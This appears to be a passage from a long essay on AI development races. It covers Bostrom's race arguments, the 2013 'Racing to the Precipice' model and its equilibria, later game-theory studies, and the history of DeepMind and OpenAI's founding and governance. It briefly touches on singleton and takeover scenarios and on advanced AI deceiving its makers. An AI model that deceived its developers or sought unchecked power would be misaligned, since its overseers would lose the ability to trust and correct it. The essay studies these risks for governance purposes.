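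### Bostrom on races and the order of inventions

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a race dynamic as a situation in which one project fears being overtaken by another, whether or not a real competitor exists. He wrote that the Allies would probably have built the atomic bomb more slowly if they had not wrongly believed that Germany might be close to having one. He expected at least a mild race dynamic in the development of superintelligence and thought a severe one was possible.

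Rival states might fight, with the one behind attacking the leader or the leader striking first to prevent an attack. But Bostrom thought most of the expected harm would come from reduced precautions, so a race between companies could turn out almost as badly as one between governments. Projects hostile to each other would also be less willing to share ideas about how to control AI.

Bostrom's main remedy was collaboration, which would reduce haste, leave more room for safety work and spread the benefits more widely. He argued that it was also in people's self-interest, because a successful superintelligence could make so many resources available that most people would prefer a guaranteed share to a tiny chance of getting everything. Few would give up one certain galaxy for a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. Bostrom noted that sharing cannot satisfy everyone who wants to be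 the richest person alive, and that a utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with happy lives would value a billion galaxies a billion times as much as one. The argument is therefore strongest for people with ordinary selfish tastes and weaker for the ambitious and the idealistic, who may be the most likely to start an AI project.

Bostrom's other response was differential technological development. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. The principle, as quoted in *Differential technological development*, is to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that protect against existential risks.

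Bostrom granted that somebody will eventually build any technology that is possible and useful, provided that research continues at all. He argued that slowing a technology is not futile even so, because it still matters when the technology arrives, who develops it and which other technologies exist by then. He also observed that scientists call slowing research futile only when they oppose cuts, and don't turn down grants because foreigners would do the same work anyway.

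Self-serving bias could explain that double standard, but Bostrom offered a second explanation. Suppose an invention brings a small benefit to its inventors and a larger harm to the world. If someone else will build it anyway, the inventors can't prevent the harm by holding back, so even fairly altruistic ones may decide to take the benefit. Racing AI developers can reason the same way.

The principle doesn't clearly favour developing AI sooner or later. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both thought that superintelligence could help protect people from molecular nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe, which is a reason to develop AI first. Yet Bostrom also expected the danger of an intelligence explosion to fall over several decades as people learned how to control AI, which is a reason to wait. He acknowledged that people now alive might prefer speed, since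 they would otherwise probably die before they could enjoy the results. Within AI research, the principle more clearly favours work on control over work that only makes systems more powerful. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thought people needed to apply it at this level. Commenting on the book in *Superintelligence 28*, a post for a weekly reading group, he argued that "AI" was too coarse a category because the field could pursue so many different kinds of system.

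### The model of 2013

By the time the book came out, its claims about races had some mathematics behind them. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, presented a short model that developed the one Shulman and Armstrong had announced two years earlier. According to MIRI's *New Paper*, the journal *AI & Society* had published it by July 2015, though later writers usually date it to 2016. The rules are as follows:

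- There are n teams trying to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
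- Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Enmity, e, is 0 when a team does not mind who succeeds and 1 when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ = 1, the largest possible gap in capability between two teams equals the advantage a team gives up by being completely safe, so a mediocre team can often win by being reckless. When μ = 3, reckless teams are much less of a threat to good ones.

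Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In the no-information case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this described AI research in 2013 fairly well, because organisations knew what resources they had but had no idea how hard the problem was.

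All the teams choose the same safety level s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth s on average and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing adds se. The expected gain from the cut is therefore εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

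With two bitter enemies (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team's expected payoff is 1/4, because it has a 1/2 chance of winning and, if it wins, a 1/2 chance of avoiding disaster. If both had chosen complete safety, each would still have had an even chance of winning, and its expected payoff would have been 1/2. But neither team can safely stop racing alone, because if one chose complete safety, the other would gain by being slightly less safe.

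In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. It wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (x/μ)^(n−1). Each team chooses the safety level s at which the gain from cutting safety slightly balances the added danger. This gives se(n − 1)/(1 − s′) = x, where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1.

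The least capable teams take the biggest risks. They probably won't win, so cutting safety adds little to the overall chance of disaster, and it may be their only way to win. The most capable team still wins, but it is less careful than it would be without rivals. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2. The higher of two capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the winner's safety level averages 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 67 per cent.

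**Public information.** If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team must choose slightly less than s − Δ to overtake, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader takes as many precautions as this allows and chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. The leader therefore takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind.

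The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

These percentages are useful for comparing situations, not for forecasting, since nobody knows the value of μ or e for a real AI race.

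### Skill, enmity, rivals and information

Raising μ from 1 to 3 cuts the risk in a race between two bitter enemies from 67 to 15 per cent if information is private, because recklessness then gains a team little. A higher μ never makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues admitted that the technology largely determines μ. The most they could suggest was steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

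People have more influence over enmity. They can build trust, share discoveries or merge their projects, and the model's results support all of these. But lower enmity helps much less under private information, when teams don't know where they stand. At μ = 1, the risk for two teams remains about one in three even as e approaches zero. If a weak team took more care, it would tend to lose to a still weaker one, which in this equilibrium is even less careful.

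In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe came to a related conclusion about rival states. The state that is behind waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. It may not wait if the rivals are very hostile and it is highly capable.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. With e = 0.5, μ = 1 and no information, two teams are completely safe, but a third raises the risk to 33 per cent. Under private information, the effect reverses once μ is high enough, because only weak teams take risks and the best team is less likely to be weak when more take part. According to the formulas, five teams become safer than two at about μ = 7.3 for e = 1, and at about μ = 3.8 for e = 0.5. The risk has already fallen to roughly 2.5 and 5 per cent at those points, so the exception gives little reason to want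 more competitors.

More recent work also supports having fewer developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. The paper also separates the pressure to race into impatience, the harm that a firm's risk-taking does to others, and the contest for the prize. A single developer would have no rivals for the prize but could still be impatient.

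Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised to find that ignorance is never worse than knowledge in their model, and is often much safer. Bostrom's book overstated this when it concluded that each increase in information makes the race more dangerous. That is right at full enmity, apart from some ties, but friendly teams do better if they can see each other's progress. In the third row of the table, where e = 0.1 and the other values are unchanged, the risk is 39 per cent under private information and only 10 per cent under public information.

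Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended sharing information when enmity is low and skill matters little, and keeping it secret otherwise. They warned that secrecy could hinder trust. *AI race*, an article on an effective altruism forum, adds that merely telling people that ignorance is safer might encourage teams to keep secrets.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) explain in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that rivals who learn about each other may compete less if they find they are far apart, or harder if they find they are close. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports, from a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh, that hidden progress may also make it harder for rivals to hold back. The advice to keep capabilities secret is therefore the least reliable lesson of the 2013 model, and it could do harm if rivals are trying to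 slow down together.

### One winner and one decision

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed that rule by varying how decisive a race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of victory. In their model, more decisive races were usually more dangerous. The 2013 model describes the extreme case, so it probably exaggerates the pressure to cut safety in a market where several companies can sell similar products for years. It also leaves out any danger from the losers, though a company that came second might still release an unsafe system.

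Each team also chooses its level of safety only once. Real developers can become stricter when their systems begin to frighten them, or laxer when a rival catches up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and *Racing to Ruin*, both from 2026, let firms choose repeatedly.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to maximum speed, while safety research also advances. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Two equally advanced, profit-seeking firms may both pause if they are only slightly past the safe limit, but they race if they are far past it. Both may still race even if safety research progresses almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

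The seemingly perverse behaviour of firms far beyond the limit reflects the model's assumption that each further step past it adds no more danger than the one before. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) makes a similar point about risks that persist after firms stop. A firm weighs the profit from another advance against the danger it adds, so if the danger is severe but no longer growing, the firm has little reason to stop. Raising the danger equally at every level of technology prolongs this kind of race, because firms that may soon lose everything have less of a future to protect. If stopping does end the danger, the same increase shortens the race.

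Bostrom had made much the same distinction in his book. A state risk lasts as long as the world remains in some condition, such as the chance of an asteroid impact, while a step risk comes from a single transition and ends with it. The 2013 model has only a step risk, the launch of the first AI. If the danger from AI is closer to a state risk, warnings that the situation is already terrible may do little to slow the racers, and a warning that the next step will make it much worse would be more persuasive.

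### Who bears the risk

In the 2013 model, every team gets nothing if there is a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this amounts to assuming a disaster hurts all teams equally. The assumption fits a loss of control over a superintelligence, but it fits a faulty product less well, because the company that sold the product may lose customers to its competitors.

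Han and colleagues explored this other possibility in *To regulate or not* (2019). Their race has W rounds. In each round, a team either follows safety rules, which lowers its payoff for that round, or ignores them and moves faster. A team that ignores the rules risks a setback that harms only itself. They used evolutionary game theory, which studies how a behaviour spreads or dies out depending on its payoff.

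A simplified case shows how this changes the results. Suppose the final prize, B, is so large that other earnings are negligible. Two safe teams finish together after W rounds and split the prize, so each averages B/2W per round, as *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) shows for the same game. Suppose also that unsafe teams move k times as fast and suffer a ruinous setback with probability p. An unsafe team then averages (1 − p)kB/W per round against a safe team, which gets nothing, and half that against another unsafe team.

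If k = 1.5, two teams do better by both being safe once p is above 1 − 1/k, or 33 per cent. But against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a team does better by being unsafe until p reaches 1 − 1/(3k), about 78 per cent. The teams therefore hurt themselves by racing only when p is between those two figures. Above 78 per cent, fear of a setback makes them careful. Below 33 per cent, both gain by moving fast, though this calculation leaves out harm to anyone else.

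*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes to the other extreme. In its model, a catastrophe strikes both players alike, whichever of them deploys AGI first. The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect a player's choice between deploying now and waiting. Only the fear of being overtaken does, so the players race as if there were no danger.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster also harms every team, but the harm does not cancel out of a team's decision, because a team can make its own AI safer and so reduce the danger if it wins. The models differ mainly over whether a developer believes that its own caution makes a difference. A developer that believes this has a reason to be careful even in a race, but one that expects a rival to cause the same catastrophe a month later has almost none, because H happens anyway and it can still gain B by going ahead.

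Some critics doubt that racing is in anyone's interest. Supporters of racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that racing increases the danger but disputes those payoffs, arguing that winning may bring less advantage than people think and that one side's decision to race makes its opponent more likely to race too. The second objection is important because a prisoner's dilemma treats the opponent's choice as fixed. If restraint by one side makes restraint by the other more likely, the model leaves out the best reason for restraint.

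### Whether safety slows developers down

All these models assume that taking precautions puts a developer at a disadvantage, which Brundage thought was the weakest part of the argument. Customers might reward companies that behave well, and many AI researchers seemed to care about safety, judging by the signatures on the 2015 open letter. Systems that work closely with people may also have to be safe to be useful. In any of these cases, a developer could work on safety for selfish reasons. Brundage considered the 2013 model too simple to fit reality well and thought it was mainly useful for testing assumptions and inspiring better models.

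A member of the reading group replied that this was beside the point, because nobody needs to worry about things companies already do out of self-interest, and people should concentrate on the cases where self-interest is not enough. That is a fair defence of studying the trade-off, but it doesn't show how common the trade-off is. Brundage and his critic could both be right about the same company. It could easily spend heavily on making its chatbot polite and reliable, which sells, and very little on checking whether a more advanced system might deceive its makers, which delays the product.

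The group's organiser also pointed out that competition need not drive precautions all the way to zero, as is commonly assumed. A team that takes no precautions wins only a ruined world, and would often do better to accept a smaller chance of winning something valuable. Bostrom's book describes equally capable teams spending nothing on safety, but as a worst case. In the 2013 formulas, safety without information is μ/(en), which is also above zero whenever skill matters even slightly.

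The model is also too optimistic in assuming that every team can achieve complete safety, knows what it must give up to do so, and understands exactly how much danger it is creating. It leaves out the overconfident developer whom Shulman and Armstrong had worried about in 2011. Including such a developer would raise the risk, because a team that underestimates the danger takes fewer precautions and is therefore more likely to win.

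### People playing the race

Equilibrium models describe what perfectly rational players would do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had real people play in pairs, repeatedly choosing between safe and unsafe development. It tested whether they responded mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. Falling behind was the main reason they made unsafe choices. This supports Bostrom's worry that laggards may cut safety once they know they are behind, and it suggests that publishing a ranking of developers could be risky even if the leader is far ahead.

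*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gave a game of this kind to AI language models. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 0.2 probability of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averages nine rounds. Unsafe development always earns a company more within a round, but at the end each company may lose everything it has earned, with a probability that depends on how often it chose to be unsafe. As in the models of Han and colleagues, a company's unsafe choices endanger only itself, so the game cannot show how players would treat a risk to everyone. The language models adopted more extreme policies than the human players and varied much less in their choices, so they are poor stand-ins for people in research on racing.

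## The view that one careful project should build it first

If close rivals make a developer careless, one remedy is a large lead. In the 2013 race model, when teams can see each other's capabilities, a leader with bitter enemies takes every precaution only if its lead is at least as large as the setback from taking them all. Supporters of a single project hoped to create such a lead by gathering the best researchers under careful management before anyone else was seriously trying.

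Their argument is strongest for the last stage of the work. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in a system that is nearly finished, so developers can't test for it years ahead, and nobody knows how long it will take to find and fix. A company with a competitor a month behind has to choose between completing its tests and keeping its lead. A project with a lead of several years can stop, look for problems and start again, and its managers can decide to do so without persuading or monitoring anyone else. A careful single project would also remove the selection effect Shulman and Armstrong had described, in which the developer least worried about the danger tends to win. This assumes that the managers will want to stop when they should, and that their lead will last until the work is finished.

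### Bostrom's singleton

People often attach the word "singleton" to this idea, but the word is older and broader. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist would all qualify. A moral code could also qualify if it spread everywhere and its followers enforced it on one another.

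Bostrom grouped such different things together because all of them could solve global coordination problems, and the first such problem he listed was dangerous arms races. He also described how AI might produce a singleton, if an agency with a decisive technological lead used that lead to prevent anyone else from catching up. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

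A company that builds AGI alone is not yet a singleton in this sense, because a government can still tax it, break it up or seize it. It might become one if its AI made it powerful enough. The case for a single project is that it would have no rivals during development, which leaves open who should be in charge afterwards. In principle, the project could take its time and then hand the finished system to an elected government.

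### One team of scientists

Hassabis cared more about having a single project than about the world order. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, interviewed him for more than thirty hours for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis never belonged to the Singularity crowd but shared its assumption that a single project offered the best chance of safe AI. He imagined bringing elite scientists to a secluded research centre to work on nothing else. He took the idea partly from the Manhattan Project and partly from *Ender's Game*, a science fiction novel about a gifted boy who trains for war on a space station.

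At his book launch in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said Hassabis liked to talk about a pedestrian crossing near DeepMind's first office in London, where the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Hassabis saw DeepMind as the new Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project is an odd model for a project meant to avoid haste. It gathered an extraordinary number of good scientists in one place, but the Allies hurried to build the bomb because they feared a German one, and the scientists did not get to decide how to use it.

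### How DeepMind found its money

Hassabis was a chess prodigy and video game designer before he earned a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. Mallaby says in Mounk's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that Hassabis met Shane Legg, a New Zealander already determined to build AGI, at a lecture on safety. Mustafa Suleyman, whom Hassabis had known since his schooldays, became the third founder of DeepMind.

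In 2010 few investors took AGI seriously, but the organisers of the Singularity Summit did. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation, mainly because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel. His talk that August was the first public mention of DeepMind. He argued that researchers should borrow the brain's general methods, such as the way it replays experiences during sleep to learn from them, rather than copy its wiring or write out the rules of thought by hand.

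One of Hassabis's co-founders had met Yudkowsky years earlier and used the connection to get them speaking slots, which came with an invitation to a party at Thiel's house. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel. Hassabis knew that Thiel played chess, so he talked about the tension between the bishop and the knight instead of his company. Thiel invited him back the next day to pitch. Thiel and his firm then invested £1.4 million of the roughly £2 million that DeepMind raised. Mallaby says the money bought half the company, a share Hassabis accepted because nobody else was willing to invest.

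Thiel was a strange patron for a project whose main attraction was that it could take its time. According to Hodson, Thiel had told the 2009 Summit that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. A developer with no rivals can still be rushed by an impatient investor or by its own eagerness to cure diseases.

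Hassabis met Musk in 2012, at a conference held by Thiel's investment fund, and arranged a tour of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Over lunch there, Musk explained that he wanted to colonise Mars so that people would have somewhere to go if things went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow them, which Musk had not considered. Metz and colleagues say that Musk soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology, and Mallaby says that he later tried to buy the company.

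Musk's reaction points to a difficulty with the plan. Anyone who believes that the first superintelligence will decide the future, and that only careful people should build it, has at least as good a reason to want to run the existing project as to support it.

### The conditions of the sale

In DeepMind's first years, Hassabis told his staff that the company would stay independent, which he believed was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He changed his mind because a small company could not afford to gather the best researchers in the field. In late 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students put themselves up for auction. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, and the three went to Google for $44 million, nearly twenty times what Thiel and his firm had invested in DeepMind.

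Hodson doubts that Hassabis had to sell, because DeepMind still had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for its research by designing games. Mallaby, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks DeepMind needed far too much capital to stay independent. Hodson's own figures support Mallaby's view. By 2017 DeepMind was spending £200 million a year on staff and losing £282 million. It would have needed many successful games to cover those losses.

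Google, Facebook and Musk all wanted to buy DeepMind. Mallaby recounts that Hassabis tested Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook over dinner by bringing up other technologies. Zuckerberg was just as excited about augmented reality and 3D printing as about AI, and Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg did not understand how important AI was. Hassabis turned Musk down because Musk had no serious computing power.

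The founders also set two conditions, according to Metz and colleagues. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions. Google accepted them and bought DeepMind in January 2014. Accounts of the price range from $600 million to $658 million.

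Hodson later revealed that a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, backed the second condition. Senior London barristers drafted it, and both companies signed it in the year before the sale. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind created it. Hodson's source, who was familiar with the transaction, considered this solid legal protection. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board, whose membership was secret.

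Even if the contract was as strong as that source believed, the board's main power would begin only once AGI existed, and someone would first have to decide that it did. Until then, Google would set the budget, pay the staff and own the computers.

### One meeting at SpaceX

The board met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. A longer version of the article by Metz and colleagues, reprinted by ABS News Service as *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), names some of the guests. Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Eric Schmidt came from Google. Reid Hoffman, an entrepreneur who had worked with Musk and Thiel at PayPal, also attended, as did Toby Ord, the FHI philosopher.

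At the board's last meeting, DeepMind's founders said they were pressing ahead and knew the technology carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He expected AI to spread disinformation and replace so many workers that the public would blame Google. He thought Google would have to share its wealth and help pay for a universal basic income. Musk agreed. Schmidt and Page thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed.

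Mallaby's book presents this as a betrayal. Musk and Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans as invited guests, and by the end of the year both were backing a competitor, OpenAI. Hassabis was understandably furious, but the board might have failed even with more loyal guests. Three of its members ran the company it was supposed to restrain, and two of those three plainly saw little need for restraint. In 2015 the people with enough money and standing to argue with Google about AGI were mostly people who might build it themselves, and of the guests named, only Ord came from outside the technology business.

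The reported discussion also covered jobs and disinformation, but the board had no decisions to make about either. It might have had more to do if the contract had given it a say in something DeepMind was already doing, such as publishing research or deciding when to test a new system.

### Project Mario

The founders next wanted to get DeepMind out of Google altogether, or at least to make it a separate legal entity. The effort became known as Project Mario. Mallaby wrote a chapter about it, which Hassabis did not like.

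Hassabis had expected DeepMind to run as a separate entity after the sale, with Google's money and computers. By 2017 he and his co-founders were increasingly worried about what Google would do with their inventions, and they tried to break away. According to ABS News Service's account, Google responded by raising the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. A source close to the company told Hodson that Google's parent, Alphabet, had also delayed by two years the date on which the founders could leave with their full proceeds from the sale. DeepMind had little bargaining power, since nearly all of its £54 million income in 2017 came from other Alphabet companies paying for its services.

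During these years Google also took over part of DeepMind. Suleyman had set up DeepMind's health division in 2016 to build an app that would warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. He promised that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services, and appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology. In November 2018 Google announced a health division of its own, and five days later it emerged that DeepMind's health division would become part of it. The partner hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contract would move without its partners' consent.

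The panel did not prevent any of this. One member, Mike Bracken, had already resigned in December 2017 because he feared it was window-dressing. According to several people Hodson spoke to, Bracken had asked Suleyman to give the members the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman scoffed at the idea. DeepMind had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, thought it was more radical than Bracken suggested, because its members owed the company no confidentiality and could criticise it in public. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the panel was free to object to the company's actions but had no power to stop them.

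Google called off talks about DeepMind's independence in 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that May. DeepMind's founders had hoped for a legal structure like those of nonprofit groups, so that no single company would control the most powerful AI.

Competition then drew DeepMind closer to Google. By Mallaby's account, DeepMind's leaders noticed OpenAI's arrival but felt far ahead, and did not really worry until it released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Hassabis told Mallaby that it was war, and that OpenAI had parked its tanks on DeepMind's lawn. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge. Mallaby considers the merger a great success that let Google overtake OpenAI within two and a half years. The merger gave Hassabis far more influence inside Google and ended any realistic prospect of leaving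 the company.

Losing the lead is as much a problem for the single-project view as losing independence. Mallaby's book describes how Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as brute-force engineering, but training larger models on more data turned out to be very productive. A team can be years ahead on one approach and behind on another, and may find out only when a competitor releases something, so it may not know how long its lead is or how long it can safely stop.

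The ban on military use failed too. In 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for essentially whatever the government wanted, including autonomous weapons, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. The commentary treats the deal as exactly what Hassabis had tried to prevent when he made the ban a condition of the sale. Alex Turner, a DeepMind employee, tried to stop the deal and resigned when he failed. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a campaign inside the company that began over Google's sales to immigration and security agencies and grew to oppose the military deal, as the Pentagon pressed AI providers to drop their restrictions. It is unclear whether the 2014 condition was still legally binding. By 2026 DeepMind was building Google's main models, so the condition no longer had any separate DeepMind technology to protect.

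### Unchecked power

The main objection to a single project is that whoever controls it may end up controlling everyone else. Bostrom made this point about singletons in 2005, writing, "All the eggs are in one basket." A badly run country today may lose a war, fall behind its neighbours, see its people emigrate or copy a better system from abroad. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to compete with or learn from, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever.

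Choosing trustworthy founders does little to solve the problem. By most accounts, DeepMind's founders sincerely cared about safety, but they still gave up control within four years because they needed money. Any AGI project is likely to need a lot of money, and whoever supplies it will want some authority over the project.

The race can also restart if other people don't trust the project's owners with unchecked power. They then have a reason to start projects of their own, and the careful project no longer has time to stop and check its work. Secrecy might delay this, but it would also make the project harder to trust.

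Supporters reply that outsiders could hold the project to account. DeepMind's experience counts against boards that the owner appoints and can ignore, but it doesn't show that every board must fail. A board that controlled the project's computers or money, or whose approval was legally required before a launch, would be much harder to ignore.

Hassabis's more ambitious answer was an international body like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and govern together. He seems to have meant two different things by this. According to a listener's notes on an interview, *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, he still thought a "CERN for AI" was the best path for the last few years before AGI. The notes call this "Avengers assembled", after the comic-book team, which suggests a joint laboratory where the best researchers finish the work. But in his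 interview with Mounk, Mallaby describes Hassabis's CERN as a body that would govern AI, with national governments perhaps enforcing its policies. Companies would keep competing under such a body, within common rules.

The joint laboratory answers the objection better. It would keep the pause that makes a single project attractive, and no company or country would own the result. But it would be much harder to set up. Governments would have to agree on who ran it and who could use what it built, and then close or merge their own projects. The real CERN has had an easier task, because finding a new particle gives no member state power over the others. A joint laboratory would also still concentrate the work in one project, so a mistake or a takeover there could affect everyone.

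### Hassabis in 2026

DeepMind's original plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, Hassabis said that the broad arcs of the plan had gone "unbelievably well". He was talking about the technology; DeepMind had by then beaten a champion at Go and predicted the structures of some 200 million proteins. He was much less happy about the conditions in which AGI was arriving, which he called "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history. He worried about a race to the bottom among the leading laboratories and asked for regulation quick enough to keep up.

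A month later he published a manifesto proposing that the United States create a body that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* compares the body to FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, and says it would cover every company producing such a model.

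This proposal is very different from relying on a secluded team of scientists. It assumes that several companies will reach the last stage at about the same time, and it relies on a regulator for the pause that a single project could have taken by itself. It also starts with one government, which would have no direct authority over developers in China.

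## The view that powerful AI should be spread among many

Hassabis worried that competition would push whoever was building AGI to rush. After Google bought DeepMind, Altman and Musk were more worried that one company would have AGI to itself. In 2015 they founded OpenAI to compete with Google and share its work freely. By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that donations could not pay for AGI and that they should not publish everything they learned.

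### Altman's proposal

On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that people could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start "a Manhattan Project for AI" and guessed that many of the 50 or so best researchers would join. He proposed that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world and that the researchers earn what they might at a successful start-up. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The two sides released many of the messages to support their positions in the later lawsuit and public dispute, so the collection is revealing but incomplete.

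Bostrom had described this kind of reasoning a year earlier, in explaining why even fairly altruistic inventors may go ahead. Altman also moved directly from the idea of stopping AI to the idea of building it first, without asking whether people could slow it down. He did promise that the project would support regulation.

Altman set out a fuller plan on 24 June. The project would try to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Safety would be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and when it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would keep discussing which work to release as open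 source code, which anyone can use and change. Musk answered, "Agree on all", and seven weeks later he hosted DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX.

The plan was less distributed than Altman described. One project would reach AGI first, and five men from the technology industry would settle the hard questions about its use.

### The quarrel with Larry Page

In court in 2026, Musk gave a simpler account of why OpenAI was founded. He testified that he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived. When Musk objected, he said, Page called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. "The reason OpenAI exists is that Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" Musk said, as reported in Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. He wanted an open-source nonprofit,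 which he saw as the opposite of Google.

Accounts differ on when the quarrel happened. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson places it at a birthday party in 2013, according to Fortune (2023). Metz and colleagues place it at Musk's 44th birthday party, in July 2015. Mother Jones' *The Oligarchy Is Afraid of Itself Too* (2026) cites a deposition in which Musk recalled a conversation from a stay at Page's house. The two men may have had the argument more than once. But if Page first used the insult in July 2015, it can't be the reason OpenAI exists, because Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan.

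Musk's quarrel with Page gives a reason to distrust Google in particular, which Altman's emails do not. A long lead is reassuring only if the leader would use it to be careful, and Page, as Musk describes him, would not. But the evidence for Page's view comes mostly from Musk, and Hassabis, who actually ran DeepMind, had made safety oversight a condition of its sale to Google.

Musk also testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent, with no counterbalance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That complaint would apply even if Page had been very cautious.

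### Two arguments in one announcement

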